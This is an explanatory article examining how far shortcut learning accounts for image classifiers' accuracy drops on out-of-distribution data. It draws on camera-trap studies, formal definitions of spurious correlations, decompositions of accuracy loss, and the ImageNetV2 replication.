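# Does shortcut learning explain why image classifiers lose accuracy out of distribution?

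## The accuracy drop and the shortcut explanation

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "coyote" or "bobcat". Developers train it on labelled pictures, then test it on labelled pictures they held back from training. Classifiers that do well on that test usually do worse on pictures from somewhere else, such as a camera or hospital that supplied none of the training pictures. A common explanation is shortcut learning, in which the classifier learns to rely on a cue that goes with the label in the training pictures, like the grass behind a cow, but not in the new ones.

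Shortcut learning convincingly explains why image classifiers lose accuracy out of distribution in some individual cases, but how much of the overall loss it accounts for is much less settled.

### How the classifiers work

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks. The network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, passes it through many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable parameters, and picks the class with the highest resulting score. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image that each respond to a local pattern, such as an edge, and stacks layers of these filters so that later layers respond to larger patterns. The newer vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mix of all the others, so distant parts of the image can interact from the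 first layer.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters that make the average error on the training set as small as possible. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines ERM by a formula that holds for images too. Written out term by term, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f_\theta(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_N), y_N)}{N}$$

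Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the training images, $y_1$ to $y_N$ their labels, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. No term in the formula refers to objects, so if using the grass lowers the average penalty as much as using the cow, ERM does not favor the cow.

Developers often start with a network already trained on a large general collection, a stage called pretraining, rather than with random parameters. They then continue training it on the images they care about. CLIP, a well-known pretrained model that Radford and colleagues published in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions to give a picture and a matching text similar vectors. It can therefore classify a picture by finding the class name whose vector is most similar to the picture's.

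### Twenty cameras

A camera trap is a camera fixed at one spot in the wild that takes a picture when an animal sets it off. Ecologists would like to train a species classifier on images from the cameras they have and use it on the ones they put up next year. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested whether that works. They collected images from twenty camera traps and trained a classifier on images from ten of them. They then used two test sets, one with images the same ten cameras took on other days and one with images from cameras not used in training.

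In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training images, here the familiar cameras. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on images of the same classes from a different source, here the new cameras. The accuracy drop is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, in percentage points. The experiment used both whole images and crops around the animal.

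| Input | Error, familiar cameras | Error, new cameras | Accuracy drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points |

The classifier correctly labeled about 81% of whole images from cameras it had trained on and about 59% of those from other cameras. Testing only on the familiar cameras would not have revealed this drop.

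The background is one possible explanation for these numbers. A fixed camera always photographs the same clearing, so if bobcats visit one clearing more than another, a classifier could use the clearing to predict the bobcat. But Beery, Van Horn and Perona didn't test directly whether their classifier used the background, and other things also change between cameras. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for measuring such drops, lists illumination, colour, camera angle, vegetation and the relative frequency of each animal. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets of 2018, so animal frequencies probably don't explain much of that drop, though the other differences could.

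The crops come closest to a test of the shortcut explanation. Cropping removes most of the scene, and it shrank the accuracy drop by about half, as one would expect if the classifier had been relying on the scene. But a crop also gives the network a larger view of the animal, which should help with small or distant animals at any camera. Comparing ratios instead of differences also gives the opposite result, since moving to new cameras multiplied the error by about 2.2 on whole images and 2.4 on crops. Neither calculation can establish that reliance on the scene caused the drop.

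Later authors have nevertheless attributed the accuracy drop to reliance on backgrounds, with varying confidence. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, writes that tests at familiar cameras overstate accuracy largely because models learn to exploit the repeated background. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) states more cautiously that classifiers "may rely" on it. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, blamed the losses in new regions on both changed backgrounds and species the classifier had never seen, which is a different problem. The 2018 experiment supports only the more cautious "may rely" wording.

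Image classifiers do lose accuracy out of distribution. Fergus reports a later study by Schneider and colleagues, who fine-tuned six convolutional networks on Canadian park images. The best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones. Accuracy still depends heavily on location for newer pretrained models. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model for biology, at 546 camera traps without site-specific training, and gave it the list of species to expect at each. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of the cameras and lay between 50% and 80% at 162 others. These results don't measure a drop from in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, because the study had no matching set of familiar cameras.

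### The shortcut explanation

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard statement of the explanation. It begins with a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these pictures does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons appear in other positions, it does no better than guessing, because it learned to tell them apart by position rather than shape.

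Geirhos and colleagues then sort the possible decision rules (mappings from images to labels) by which tests they pass.

| Decision rule | Training images | ID test | OOD test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformative: "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting: fits only the training examples | passes | fails | fails |
| Shortcut: go by position | passes | passes | fails |
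| Intended: go by shape | passes | passes | passes |

An ID test can't separate the last two rows, because position predicts class as well in that test as it did in training. Only a test that breaks the link between position and class can separate them. Which rules count as shortcuts also depends on which link the test breaks. In the toy problem, the moons are smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels works too. That rule fails once the sizes vary, but it would still work on a test that only moved the shapes.

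On this account, a network learns a shortcut only if the data offer one, as photographs of cows on pasture do, and training favours it over the intended solution. Geirhos and colleagues think training often does, because a network trained to discriminate between classes needs only some feature that separates them and tends to learn an easy one. Which features are easy depends partly on the architecture. Their star-and-moon network was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, and they note that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut.

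Their best-known example is a cow that a network fails to recognise on a beach, for which they cite Beery, Van Horn and Perona. The example illustrates the idea well but is very weak evidence, because in the 2018 paper it consists of three pictures in the opening figure. That paper's measurements are the camera-trap error rates above.

A more serious problem is that the scheme, taken literally, makes the explanation true by definition. Suppose a network recognises animals by their outlines, and the new cameras are too out of focus to show them. Its rule passes the ID test and fails the OOD test, so it belongs in the shortcut row, even though recognising an animal by its outline is nothing like recognising it by the grass around it. If every rule with an accuracy drop is a shortcut, then "shortcuts cause the drop" only restates that there is a drop. The claim is informative when a shortcut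 is a particular cue in the image, such as background or position, that we can identify without first looking at the OOD score.

### What "spurious" means

The link between such a cue and the label is usually called a spurious correlation. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, but machine-learning papers use the term in several ways. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 of these papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common meaning, in 126 papers, was a correlation that fails to generalise to new data. Papers also described spurious correlations as irrelevant to the task (104 papers), socially or ethically harmful (80), or ones that a human wouldn't use (53), and many combined several of these meanings.

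The definitions of "spurious" often agree, but not always. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that picked up a metal token that hospital staff place on the patient before an X-ray, and the token is spurious under every definition. Tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon drives both, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense but still good for prediction. Similarly, a classifier that relies on an animal's fur texture may work differently from a human observer and still be right at every new camera, so showing that a network works differently from a human does not show why it loses accuracy.

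For explaining an accuracy drop, the generalisation sense is the relevant one, and "spurious" has that sense from here on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) puts it formally by splitting an image $x$ into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$. With $y$ for the label,

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

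In words, bobcats have the same shape at the new cameras, but they no longer stand in front of the same trees.

The inequality alone is too broad to define a shortcut. If fog covers every picture at the new site, whatever the species, the appearance of the pictures given the label has changed, so the fog satisfies the inequality. But fog did not predict anything in training, so no network can have learned it as a shortcut. The definition must also require that the cue carried information about the label in the training data. *UNMASK* includes such a condition: for some label $y$ and some value $a$ of the attribute $A$, $P_{\text{train}}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y=y)$. A shortcut is therefore a cue that predicts the label in training but whose link to the label disappears or reverses in the test data.

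Spurious correlations are properties of the data, and *UNMASK* adds that a trained model may use only some of them. A model's reliance on a cue is how much its predictions change when one alters that cue and leaves the rest of the image alone, so it has to be measured on the network.

Other definitions are in use, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) criticises the field for still lacking a unified one. Bell and Wang add a criticism that applies to the generalisation sense in particular: researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation should generalise to, and no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. A claim that the background is a shortcut therefore needs to name the test set.

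### A weak and a strong reading

The claim that shortcut learning explains the accuracy drop can mean that shortcuts cause some OOD errors (the weak reading) or that they cause most of the drop (the strong reading). The whole-image classifier of 2018 lost 22 points. The strong reading implies that more than 11 of those points were lost because of cues like the background, while one point would be enough for the weak reading.

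The weak reading is easy to accept. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), for example, studies the faint traces that cameras and file compression leave in images. Training a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to be less sensitive to these traces raised its accuracy on three shifted test sets for the ImageNet photo collection: from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted images, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Some of that gain may come from the image alterations used in training rather than from reduced sensitivity to the traces. Even if all of it came from removing the shortcut, the network still misclassified 70% of the sketches.

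Researchers often use this kind of evidence to support much broader claims. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning as ubiquitous and treat the general lack of OOD generalisation as a reason to work on overcoming shortcut learning, but they don't estimate how much it contributes to any particular accuracy drop. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) treats it as well known that ERM-trained networks tend to rely on spurious correlations and that this degrades their performance under shift. These claims could all be true whether shortcuts cause a tenth of the lost accuracy or nine tenths.

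The dispute is over the strong reading. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call the attribution to spurious correlations the "prevailing narrative" and object that nobody knows how much reliance on these correlations contributes to the drop in practice. They argue that many tasks show a large drop that spurious correlations can't straightforwardly explain, and that networks also learn features uncorrelated with the label, which can reduce accuracy when those features change. If they are right, a developer could remove every shortcut from a training set and still lose much of the accuracy on images from a new camera.

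## What must be shown before a drop is put down to shortcuts

To avoid a circular explanation, an investigator has to identify the shortcut without using the accuracy drop, but published definitions don't always make this possible. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) defines core features as those used by an ideal classifier, the one with the lowest worst-case error across all the sources of images it might meet. All other features are spurious. This definition works in a proof, where the researchers choose the sources. With real photographs nobody has the ideal classifier, so an investigator may end up inferring from the failure itself that a classifier used spurious features.

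In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) call a cue spurious for a class if it has no semantic relation to the class but correlates with that label much more than with the others. Researchers can apply this definition before testing any classifier, but they have to judge whether a cue is semantically related to the class. The paper's examples include planes over the sea that networks take for ships, and dogs with pointy ears that networks take for cats. But pointy ears are part of the animal, and many people would call them a reasonable sign of a cat.

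A safer method is to describe the cue clearly enough that two people would agree on whether an image has it ("grass fills the background"), then label both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images for it. We can then check from the images alone whether the cue's link to the class has changed, even if a classifier loses no accuracy.

### Four claims

With a named cue, the shortcut explanation comes down to four claims. For bobcats and the clearing behind them, they are:

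1. The cue predicts the label in the training images. Bobcats appear in front of this clearing more often than other animals do.
2. The classifier uses the cue. Its predictions change when someone replaces the clearing and leaves the bobcat alone.
3. The link between cue and label changes in the test images. At the new cameras, other animals stand in front of similar clearings.
4. This change costs the points lost. The classifier would have kept them if the new cameras had paired animals and clearings as the old ones did.

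A cue can predict the label without the classifier using it, for instance if the cue is too hard to detect, so the classifier's use of the cue needs its own evidence. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe to create such a case. A simple classifier using pretrained features could tell animals from plants but did no better than chance at telling the continents apart, so a correlation between continent and label would help it little.

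The weak and strong readings of the explanation differ only in how many of the lost points the fourth claim must cover.

### Why training adopts a shortcut

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a classifier can come to use the background even when the animal alone determines the label and the background is no simpler to learn. They studied deliberately easy tasks, in which the core features determine the label perfectly and the cue takes only two values, like green and yellow backgrounds for cows and camels. For linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, they proved that two properties of the training data can lead to reliance on the cue.

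Nagarajan and colleagues call one of these a geometric skew. It affects the max-margin classifier, which is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On handwritten digits and small photographs, larger training sets required larger weights. They take this as an observed fact and suspect that larger sets contain more hard images.

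Now suppose most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, with a few exceptions. A classifier that ignores the background must separate all the images by shape, which takes weights of size $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. If it uses the background for the typical images, it needs shape mainly for the few exceptions, which takes weights of a much smaller size, $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$. The second solution has smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier is closer to it. With $r = \|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and a cue that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the cue satisfies

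$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, for example, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an image's score by at least 1.2, so an image with the minimum required score of 1 falls to −0.2 or below and gets the wrong label. As the correlation disappears, the two sizes become similar and $r$ approaches 1. The upper bound on the weight then approaches zero, so the weight does too.

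The other property, a statistical skew, is that some combinations of cue and label are more common than others. It matters because of how training works. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the average penalty. At the start all images have about the same penalty and therefore equal influence. If the cue agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the images, the first steps push its weight up in proportion to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.95. Later steps could undo this, but by then the penalties are small and so are the steps. After training time $t$, the cue's contribution to the score, relative to that of the core features, is at most a constant times

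$$\frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{\ln t}.$$

Squaring the training time only halves this bound.

To test statistical skew alone, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set in which the cue had no correlation with the label, then duplicated images in which the cue matched the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplication makes a combination more common without making the images harder to separate, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue, both for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs, with coloured lines as the cue. But even the network trained on the balanced photographs was not completely robust. The paper tentatively attributes this to causes specific to how neural networks learn.

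### A loss without a visible shortcut

Nagarajan and colleagues also found a large drop in accuracy when the obvious cue was unrelated to the label. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green at random, so colour gave no information about the animal. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training photographs were green. When every test photograph was green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more.

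Given the claims above, colour can't be the shortcut here, because it never predicted the label. The paper proposes a less visible shortcut, the difference between the blue and green channels. Each tinted photograph consists of these two channels, which hold the same picture at different strengths. Subtracting green from blue therefore leaves a normal picture if the tint is blue and a negative if it is green. If a network learned to recognise cats partly from this difference, the pattern would be reversed in green photographs. The difference thus predicts the label in nearly all the training images but misleads the network in the test images.

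A related experiment on tinted digits supports this account. Networks trained on digits with equal strength in both channels stayed accurate when the tint changed. If unfamiliar colours alone caused the loss, these networks should have lost accuracy too.

Whether the cats and dogs example supports the shortcut explanation depends on what counts as a cue. The difference between channels meets the formal definition, but nobody would have listed it in advance, and the paper's argument that the network used it is informal. If any combination of pixel values can be a cue, a determined enough search could probably find one behind most failures, and the explanation becomes circular again. An investigator who finds such a cue after the fact should at least use it to predict the result of a new experiment, as Nagarajan and colleagues did with the digits.

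In another of their examples, the feature they changed never carried information about the label. They drew a line in one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image and made it brighter at test time. The ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27%. When they removed the photograph from that channel and left only the line, brightening the line did not lower accuracy. They argue that the network had learned to recognise the object partly from that channel and couldn't separate it from the line. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe feature contamination, another way to lose accuracy without a shortcut.

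### Attraction, switch and failure

Even when a cue predicts the label and training gives it weight, accuracy need not fall. Li (2026) shows this in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each "image" consists of two numbers, a core feature $Z$ and a shortcut $S$, which are each $+1$ or $-1$, like the label $Y$. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_Z Z + w_S S$, where $w_Z$ and $w_S$ are its weights.

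In the first version of the model, $Z$ always equals the label. $S$ agrees with the label in a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the images, so $\rho$ is 1 for a perfect shortcut, 0 for a useless one and negative for a misleading one. Starting from $w_S = 0$, the slope of the training penalty as $w_S$ increases is

$$-\rho_{\text{train}}\,\sigma(-w_Z),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that is always positive. Whenever the shortcut is useful in training, the slope is negative and training gives it some weight. Li calls this attraction. But with a standard extra penalty on large weights, the final weights satisfy $0 < w_S < w_Z$. The core feature always outvotes the shortcut, and the classifier makes no errors on any test source. Changing the shortcut would alter its scores but none of its answers.

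The second version makes the core feature unreliable as well, so that it agrees with the label in a share $(1+\gamma)/2$ of the images. Once $\rho_{\text{train}}$ exceeds $\gamma$, the shortcut outvotes the core feature and the classifier always answers with $S$. What this switch costs depends on the test source. The classifier's error there exceeds that of a rule using only $Z$ by

$$\frac{\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

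which Li counts as a failure only if it is positive. Li simulated a case with $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.80$ and two different test sources. The formulas give these accuracies:

| Source | Shortcut rule | Core rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 90% | 77.5% |
| Test, $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$ | 85% | 77.5% |
| Test, $\rho_{\text{test}} = -0.30$ | 35% | 77.5% |

In the middle row, accuracy drops by 5 points entirely because the shortcut's link to the label weakened, so all four claims hold. But a classifier without the shortcut would be 7.5 points less accurate on the same images. In the last row, accuracy drops by 55 points, and removing the shortcut would recover 42.5 of them. The accuracy lost when the link changes is therefore different from the accuracy a developer could recover by removing the shortcut, and a study should specify which of the two it measures.

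Li's error-free first version is compatible with the results of Nagarajan and colleagues, who found reliance on the cue even with a perfect core feature, because Li's core feature is a single clean number. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the max-margin classifier also ignores the cue in such a simple dataset, and that the geometric skew appears when the core information is spread over many features and some images are harder than others, as in photographs. Li's model therefore proves that attraction without failure is possible, but we can't use it to estimate how common that is in image classifiers.

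### Counting the points

The following calculation illustrates, with invented numbers, how one could count the points a changed link costs. Call an image a conflict image if the cue points to a different class from the true label, like a cow on a beach. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the ID images and $q$ of the OOD images, and the rest are conflict images. Let accuracy on agreeing and conflict images be $a$ and $b$ in distribution and $a'$ and $b'$ out of distribution. Then

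$$\text{drop} = \big[pa + (1-p)b\big] - \big[qa' + (1-q)b'\big].$$

Adding and subtracting $qa + (1-q)b$, the accuracy the classifier would have if only the mix of agreeing and conflict images changed, gives

$$\text{drop} = (p-q)(a-b) + q(a-a') + (1-q)(b-b').$$

The product $(p-q)(a-b)$ is the part of the drop in accuracy due to the changed mix. It is zero if the mix stays the same or if the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of image. The other two products are the parts due to changes in accuracy within each kind of image.

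If $p = 0.95$, $q = 0.50$, $a = 0.97$, $b = 0.60$, $a' = 0.87$ and $b' = 0.50$, accuracy falls from 95.15% to 68.5%, a drop of 26.65 points. The changed mix accounts for $0.45 \times 0.37$, or 16.65 points. Lower accuracy on agreeing images accounts for 5 points, and lower accuracy on conflict images accounts for another 5. The cue then explains about 62% of the drop, which would support the strong reading.

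That conclusion assumes that the cue causes the 37-point gap between agreeing and conflict images. Conflict images may be harder for other reasons. For example, someone who photographs a cow on a beach may be standing further away. Bell and colleagues offer a way to check. They train one network normally and another with extra weight on rare combinations of class and cue, which makes the cue less useful in training. They then compare the two networks on the group with the worst accuracy. Their statistic $K$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two networks give to that group's correct labels, and it is high if the reweighted network does much better.

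$K$ was 1.32 on Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water, and 2.39 on CelebA, which shows celebrity faces. On NICO++, which shows objects in varied contexts, it was −0.47. Yet the accuracy of normally trained networks varied widely across groups on both Waterbirds and NICO++, with standard deviations of 12.65 and 11.14 points. Accuracy can therefore differ about as much between groups when the correlation seems to cause little of the difference. $K$ is an imperfect check because it requires accurate labels for the cue, and a low value could also mean that reweighting failed to reduce reliance. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat $a - b$ as a measure of reliance.

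The losses within each kind of image are just as hard to interpret. If the new photographs also lack a watermark that the classifier relied on, accuracy will fall on both agreeing and conflict images, and the formula will not count that loss in the background's share. The remainder can therefore include losses from other shortcuts, so it does not estimate how much of the drop shortcuts leave unexplained.

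The calculation also uses the accuracy gap between agreeing and conflict images in the ID set, but the gap in the OOD set could equally be used. Both gaps are 37 points in the example. If accuracy on OOD conflict images were 30% instead of 50%, however, the drop would be 36.65 points and the OOD gap 57 points. Using the ID gap, the changed mix would then account for 16.65 points, or 45% of the drop, which would refute the strong reading. Using the OOD gap, it would account for 25.65 points, or 70%, which would support that reading.

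### Splitting real drops

Şimşek and colleagues applied a similar calculation to real images, but grouped them by difficulty instead of by a named cue. They trained ten copies of a network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and averaged the probabilities that the copies gave to each class. For an image $x$ with average probabilities $p^1$ to $p^{10}$, they computed the entropy

$$s(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{10} p^j \log p^j,$$

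which is zero if all copies are certain of the same class and highest if every class looks equally likely. Averaged over the course of training, this is the image's confusion score.

They compared the CIFAR-10 test set with three other collections that have the same ten classes.

| Test set | Accuracy | Mean confusion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 0.357 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 71% | 0.550 |
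| CIFAR-10.2 | 69% | 0.538 |
| CINIC-10 | 57% | 0.640 |

Most of the drop came from images with high confusion scores, which were more common in the new sets. Şimşek and colleagues predicted OOD accuracy fairly well by keeping the original test set's accuracy at each confusion level and changing only the share of images at each level. This is the changed-mix calculation with many groups instead of two. It worked best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10, and they attribute the poor CINIC-10 result to wrong labels in that dataset.

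This is evidence neither for nor against shortcuts. The prediction misses the standard kind of shortcut, because networks that all classify a plane over the sea as a ship agree with each other and so give the image a low confusion score. Şimşek and colleagues list this as a limitation. They describe the high-scoring images as containing "weak spurious correlations", such as a white background that goes with several classes, and also as lacking clear features of the object, such as a plane's wings or tail. They based this description on looking at the images, without removing any cue. The drop could therefore come from the white backgrounds or from the missing wings, and only the backgrounds would be shortcuts.

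*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting OOD accuracy, similarly reports that current methods fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations between groups and labels. It also tested five of these methods on the separate categories of PACS, where there was no such strong correlation, and they no longer failed. Their average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79.

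A more general approach is to ask whether the images changed or the relation between images and labels did. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two on a shared set, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the training and the target data. Let $R_P(x)$ be the average error on inputs $x$ with the training data's labels and $R_Q(x)$ the same with the target data's labels. Writing $P$, $S$ and $Q$ for the training, shared and target inputs, the rise in error is

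$$\big(E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]\big) + E_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The first bracket measures the drop due to familiar but harder inputs, and the last measures the drop due to unfamiliar ones. The middle bracket measures the drop due to the same inputs having different labels. Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which dataset an input came from, and use its uncertainty to find the shared inputs.

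They applied this to satellite images labelled by land use, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. Raw images are hard to compare, so they used the features in the network's second-to-last layer as the inputs. They split the drop for ordinary training and for DANN, which trains the network to produce features that look alike in both datasets.

| Source of the drop | Ordinary training | DANN |
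| --- | --- | --- |
| More of the harder familiar inputs | 2.82 points | 0.25 points |
| Same features, different labels | −0.04 points | 5.29 points |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.62 points | 1.49 points |
| Total | 7.40 points | 7.03 points |

A shortcut is a cue whose link to the label changes, but the drop it causes doesn't always appear in the middle row, so that row alone can't rule out a shortcut problem in ordinary training. A cow on a beach is labelled a cow in both datasets. If the network's features record both the cow and the beach, the label for those features hasn't changed. The image is merely rare in training, and the drop appears under unfamiliar inputs. If the features record only the beach, the same features now go with a different label, and the drop appears in the middle row. In the DANN column, the images are the same and the total drop is similar, but the largest part of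 it is in a different row, which shows how much the features matter.

The method can measure how many points of the drop come from a shortcut if someone labels the cue. Cai and colleagues allow any property of the data to replace the inputs, including whether the cue agrees with the label. The method then calculates the points lost to the changed mix by applying the ID gap to part of the change and the OOD gap to the rest. In the example where the two gaps gave 16.65 and 25.65 points, their choice of shared set gives about 24.2. They note that other choices are equally legitimate, though their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice.

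Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with the choice by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the changes could happen. For the same example it gives the midpoint, 21.15 points or 58% of the drop. This answer is unique, but averaging is still a convention. The method also requires a known causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and every variable in it must be observed. They give an example in which two different causal processes produce exactly the same change in performance but deserve different explanations, so accuracy data can't distinguish between them.

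Newer methods break down a performance loss in more detail, but they also start from variables someone has already named. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides a risk-prediction model's loss among baseline variables, other variables given the baseline, and outcomes given both. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for the subgroups with the largest losses, after an expert has set the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting. To use either method on photographs, someone would first need to label the backgrounds, watermarks or other suspected cues.

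## Measuring the drop before explaining it

All of these methods divide up a measured drop in accuracy, and the measurement can mislead. If a new test set has more wrong labels or harder photographs than the old one, a classifier will lose accuracy on it whatever cues it relies on.

Most of the evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its validation set of 50,000 photographs is the usual ID test. Researchers have built many OOD test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the six below are among the most widely used.

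| Test set | Contents | Effect on likely cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from ImageNet's main source, chosen by nearly the same procedure | Keeps most of them |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in random rooms and positions | Breaks the link between class and background, viewpoint or rotation |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Unknown, since it depends on why the ResNet-50 failed |
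| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | Changes or removes natural texture, and often the background |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | Removes colour, most texture and usually the background |
| ImageNet-C | Validation photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression | Keeps the background but damages fine texture |

Removing a cue is a weaker test of shortcut learning than breaking the cue's link to the label. A network that relies on fur to recognize cats will do badly on a pencil drawing of a cat, which has no fur. But fur is a good sign of a cat in nearly any photograph, and it is a shortcut only if drawings are the test data of interest.

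ImageNet-C uses the same photographs as the ID test, so neither wrong labels nor the choice of photographs can create the drop. However, noise can hide the object as well as the cues around it. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the right comparison for each is ID accuracy on the same 200 classes.

### A new test set from the same source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 to find out whether years of testing on the same validation set had made accuracy scores too high. They collected candidate photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select those that belonged to a given class. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency. For each class, Recht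 and colleagues estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in the original validation set and sampled ten of the new candidates to match it.

Accuracy on the new set was 11 to 14 points lower. A ResNet-152, a deeper version of the ResNet-50, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 photographs, chance explains about one point of the drop. Overfitting to the old validation set doesn't explain the results well either, because it should hurt the newest networks most, but the more accurate networks lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount.

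Recht et al. suspected that the choice of photographs contributed to the drop, so they built two more versions of the test set from the same pool of candidates, using images with higher selection frequencies. They checked the labels in all three versions by hand.

| Version | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
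| Every photograph at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The drop on ImageNetV2 disappears if the test uses only photographs that nearly every worker recognised. This makes ImageNetV2 a poor place to look for the standard kind of shortcut. If cows usually stand on grass in one set of Flickr photographs, they should also do so in another set from the same years, so a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows should do about as well on both.

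### How noisy votes made the new photographs harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matched version was less recognisable than the original, despite the matching, because Recht and colleagues estimated each selection frequency from only about ten workers. A photograph that 60% of all workers would select sometimes gets eight votes out of ten by luck. The unfiltered Flickr pool contains many such photographs, while the original validation set had already been filtered. So among photographs with eight votes, a larger share of the Flickr ones got there by luck.

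Engstrom and colleagues work this out exactly for a simple model. Let $p_1(s)$ be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet and $p_{\text{flickr}}(s)$ the distribution in the pool, and suppose they are beta distributions (a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ and $(\alpha, \beta)$. If $n$ workers judge each photograph, matching produces

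$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{flickr}}(s).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, about 29% of the new test set looks like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%, but it stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

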